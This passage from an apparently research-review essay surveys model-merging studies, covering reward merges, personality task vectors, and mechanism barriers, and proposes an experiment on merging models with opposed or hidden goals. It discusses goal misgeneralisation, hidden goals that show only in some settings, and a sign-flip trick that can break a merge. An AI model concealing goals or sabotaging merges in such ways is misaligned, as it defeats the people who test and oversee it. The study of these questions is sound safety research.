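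Other comparisons are less favourable to merging. Shi and colleagues trained three Llama-2-7B models, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. When they gave the three goals equal importance, combining the models' logits earned 12.8% more reward than averaging their weights. Xie and colleagues also argue that merging models trained on separate rewards is suboptimal, and propose training the parents on several rewards before merging. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that a merge can do poorly on every reward if the parents differ greatly.

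The results of merging can vary even among closely related objectives. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) merged pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models, each optimised for a different measure of how faithfully its explanations reflect its answers. Most merges improved on their parents, but those with a parent optimised for the paraphrasing measure sometimes scored below both parents, and occasionally below the base model.

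These experiments all measure rewards, but a model trained for a reward may not have that reward as its goal. Rame and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation as a risk, in which a model learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it elsewhere. If both parent models had learned such goals, the merged model could score well on both rewards without pursuing either.

### Adding and subtracting personality traits

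Some researchers have tried to merge traits that sound more like motives. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each to show a high or low level of one of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They interviewed the models with a 44-item personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

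Adding a single task vector to the base model gave fine control over the trait score. For coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, the correlation between coefficient and score was above 0.9. The agreeableness score could range from 1.1 to 4.9. At a coefficient of 1.0, the low-agreeableness model described itself as interested only in people who could help it. At 2.0, it threatened to use people and throw them away.

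Control was weaker when Sun and colleagues combined all five traits. The average correlation fell to 0.58 with task arithmetic and 0.65 with DARE added. Some of this drop may come from the smaller range of coefficients, 0.1 to 0.4, which they chose because larger totals damaged instruction-following. The task vectors also overlapped, with cosine similarities above 0.3. Describing the desired traits in the prompt worked better than any merge, with a correlation of 0.83.

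Subtracting a trait did not reliably produce its opposite. The table shows the questionnaire scores.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

If the vectors had simple opposites, the last row would be higher than the first. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the score, but their figures show that it fell for all five traits. They noticed that these models often replied that an AI has no feelings, and suggest that subtraction also removed some general conversational ability, which would explain why the scores fell in both directions.

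These results mostly concern style. The disagreeable model talked about exploiting people, but nobody tested whether it would do so when given the opportunity. Sun and colleagues came a little closer to testing preferences when they merged the vectors into a model that can interpret images. Human judges found that it responded more warmly to pictures liked by people with the matching trait, but the model still only described its reactions.

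The five-trait merges also never combined the high and low versions of the same trait. An equal merge of a highly agreeable and a highly disagreeable parent would have been a better test of conflict between parents. It might have produced a moderate character, or one that was kind to some users and hostile to others.

### Parents that reach the same answer differently

Two parents can agree on nearly every test and still rely on different features of the input. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of one BERT model fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds and scored similarly on the standard test. But some used sentence structure, while others mostly compared the words and could label "the cat scared the dog" as following from "the dog scared the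 cat".

Averaging models of the same kind worked well, but there was often a barrier between models of different kinds, a stretch of the straight line between their weights where the averaged model had a higher loss than either parent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) notes that grouping 100 of these models by strategy produces essentially the same groups as sorting them by whether low-loss lines connect them.

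Lubana and colleagues found similar barriers in image classifiers. They trained some models on pictures with a small box whose position revealed the correct class, and these models learned to use the box. Others, trained on pictures without the box, learned to recognise the objects. Loss stayed low along a curved path between the two kinds of model, but not along the straight path that linear merging follows, even after the team reordered the neurons to match.

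Further training may not change what a model relies on. Lubana and colleagues took a classifier trained on pictures, 60% of which contained a box whose position indicated the correct answer, and fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. With a small learning rate, it reached 75.8% accuracy on ordinary pictures, but accuracy fell to 17.5% when they put the box in a random position. When they kept the box in the right position and swapped in an unrelated picture, the model gave the answer indicated by the box 90.1% of the time. A safety-trained parent model might likewise behave well on its safety data but still rely on whatever drove its earlier behaviour.

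If goals depend on internal mechanisms in the same way, merging two parents with different mechanisms might produce a model with no coherent goal. A barrier between the parents would be a warning sign, but its absence would not prove that they share a mechanism. Lubana and colleagues point out that a straight line with no barrier can sometimes join models with different mechanisms, especially if the mechanisms are about equally complex. Both studies also used small classifiers, which choose a label without having to plan.

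### Whether a merge can switch between aims

A merged model can have different goals in different contexts only if something in the prompt determines which goal applies. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, tested a simpler kind of switching. They trained one parent model to reason at length before answering and another to answer directly, then merged the two. A user should have been able to request either mode.

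In the merges of Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, response length mostly followed the parent with the larger share, whichever mode the prompt requested. Neither parent had learned to switch modes on request, and merging did not create that ability. When the team instead trained each parent on a mixture of 70% one mode and 30% the other, both parents learned to follow the request, and their merges kept the two modes apart. This fits the general pattern that merging preserves what the parents share.

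Each parent could still shape the merged model's behavior in different contexts without an explicit switch. If one parent's training affected only its answers about groceries and the other's only its answers about flights, a merge might keep both effects because they would rarely conflict. The bad medical advice that outlasted broad misalignment suggests that a parent's influence can persist mainly in the field it was trained on. But a user who asked about food on a flight might get an answer that followed either parent's goal or neither.

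### Is a merge a compromise between agents?

Lee and colleagues make the most developed argument for describing a merge this way. They treat each parent as an agent whose utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. In the kettle example, each parent's expected utility is −0.72 when it chooses alone, −1.40 under the geometric mean and −1.93 under the coin toss. Both parents therefore lose less utility under the geometric mean than under the coin toss.

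Merging can sometimes benefit both parents. Suppose each parent recommends the middle kettle 60% of the time, its own alternative almost 40% of the time and the other parent's alternative one time in a million. The equal merge recommends the middle kettle 99.8% of the time, and each parent's expected utility rises from −0.67 to −0.53. Lee and colleagues prove that every member can gain when there are three or more options. Such gains are impossible with only two options or under an arithmetic mean. For some groups of agents, no set of positive shares makes every member better off.

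It is unclear what this gain means. An agent with logarithmic utility would do best by always choosing its most probable option, yet each parent spreads its choices across the options. Both parents gain here mainly because the merge more often chooses the kettle, which they already prefer. Logarithmic utility matches how language models learn to predict text, but that does not show that it measures a model's goals.

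Shi and colleagues supply a stronger objection. They prove that, with the usual training penalty, sometimes no weighted average of the parents' weights gives the best model for the combined reward. They also describe a way to break a merge without changing either parent's behaviour. An attention layer multiplies two sets of weights, so reversing the sign of both leaves its output unchanged. If someone does this to one parent, averaging it with the other can nearly cancel those weights. Fine-tuning from a common base is unlikely to reverse signs like this, but the example shows that a merge depends partly on how the parents store their behaviour, which should not matter in a compromise between what two agents want.

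Averaging is always a compromise between the parents' weights. *Pareto Merging* (Chen and Kwok, 2024) shows that task arithmetic finds the point with the smallest total squared distance from suitably scaled versions of the parents, and that rewarded soups solve a weighted form of the same problem. But nobody trained either parent to keep its weights close to another model's. A small change in weights can also change behaviour greatly, as when a few training steps on harmful examples destroy refusal.

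Joint training may also find solutions that merging can't. The merged activation oracles lacked an ability that appeared when one oracle was trained on both tasks together, and a plan that serves two conflicting goals might similarly require skills that neither parent has. A merge can fairly be called a compromise if its choices fit the pattern in the kettle example, but this doesn't mean that two agents survive inside the model and bargain over each answer.

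### The test that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that merges language models that have opposed goals, or one that merges a model that has a hidden goal with another model. The existing evidence comes from studies that use rewards, personality questionnaires or classifiers.

A direct test would start with one base model and train two parents towards conflicting aims, such as promoting rival products, with task vectors of similar length. The researchers would first confirm that each parent pursued its aim in new situations, then give the merged model hundreds of choices that included an acceptable middle option. With parents like those in the kettle example, the merged model would choose the middle option 39% of the time if it had one parent's goal or picked between the parents' goals by coin toss, and 72% of the time if it followed the geometric mean of their probabilities.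 The other two options would separate the first two cases, because a merged model with parent A's goal would choose B's favourite 1% of the time, compared with about 30% for a coin toss.

The researchers could also average the two parents' logits and compare the result with the merge. If the averaged logits gave a consistent compromise while the merged weights gave erratic choices, the erratic choices would come from averaging the weights. To test for a hidden goal, they would need to repeat the choices in settings where the parent's behavior reveals the goal and in settings where the goal stays hidden. A merge that looked harmless in both might have lost the goal, or it might still have the goal but show it under different conditions.
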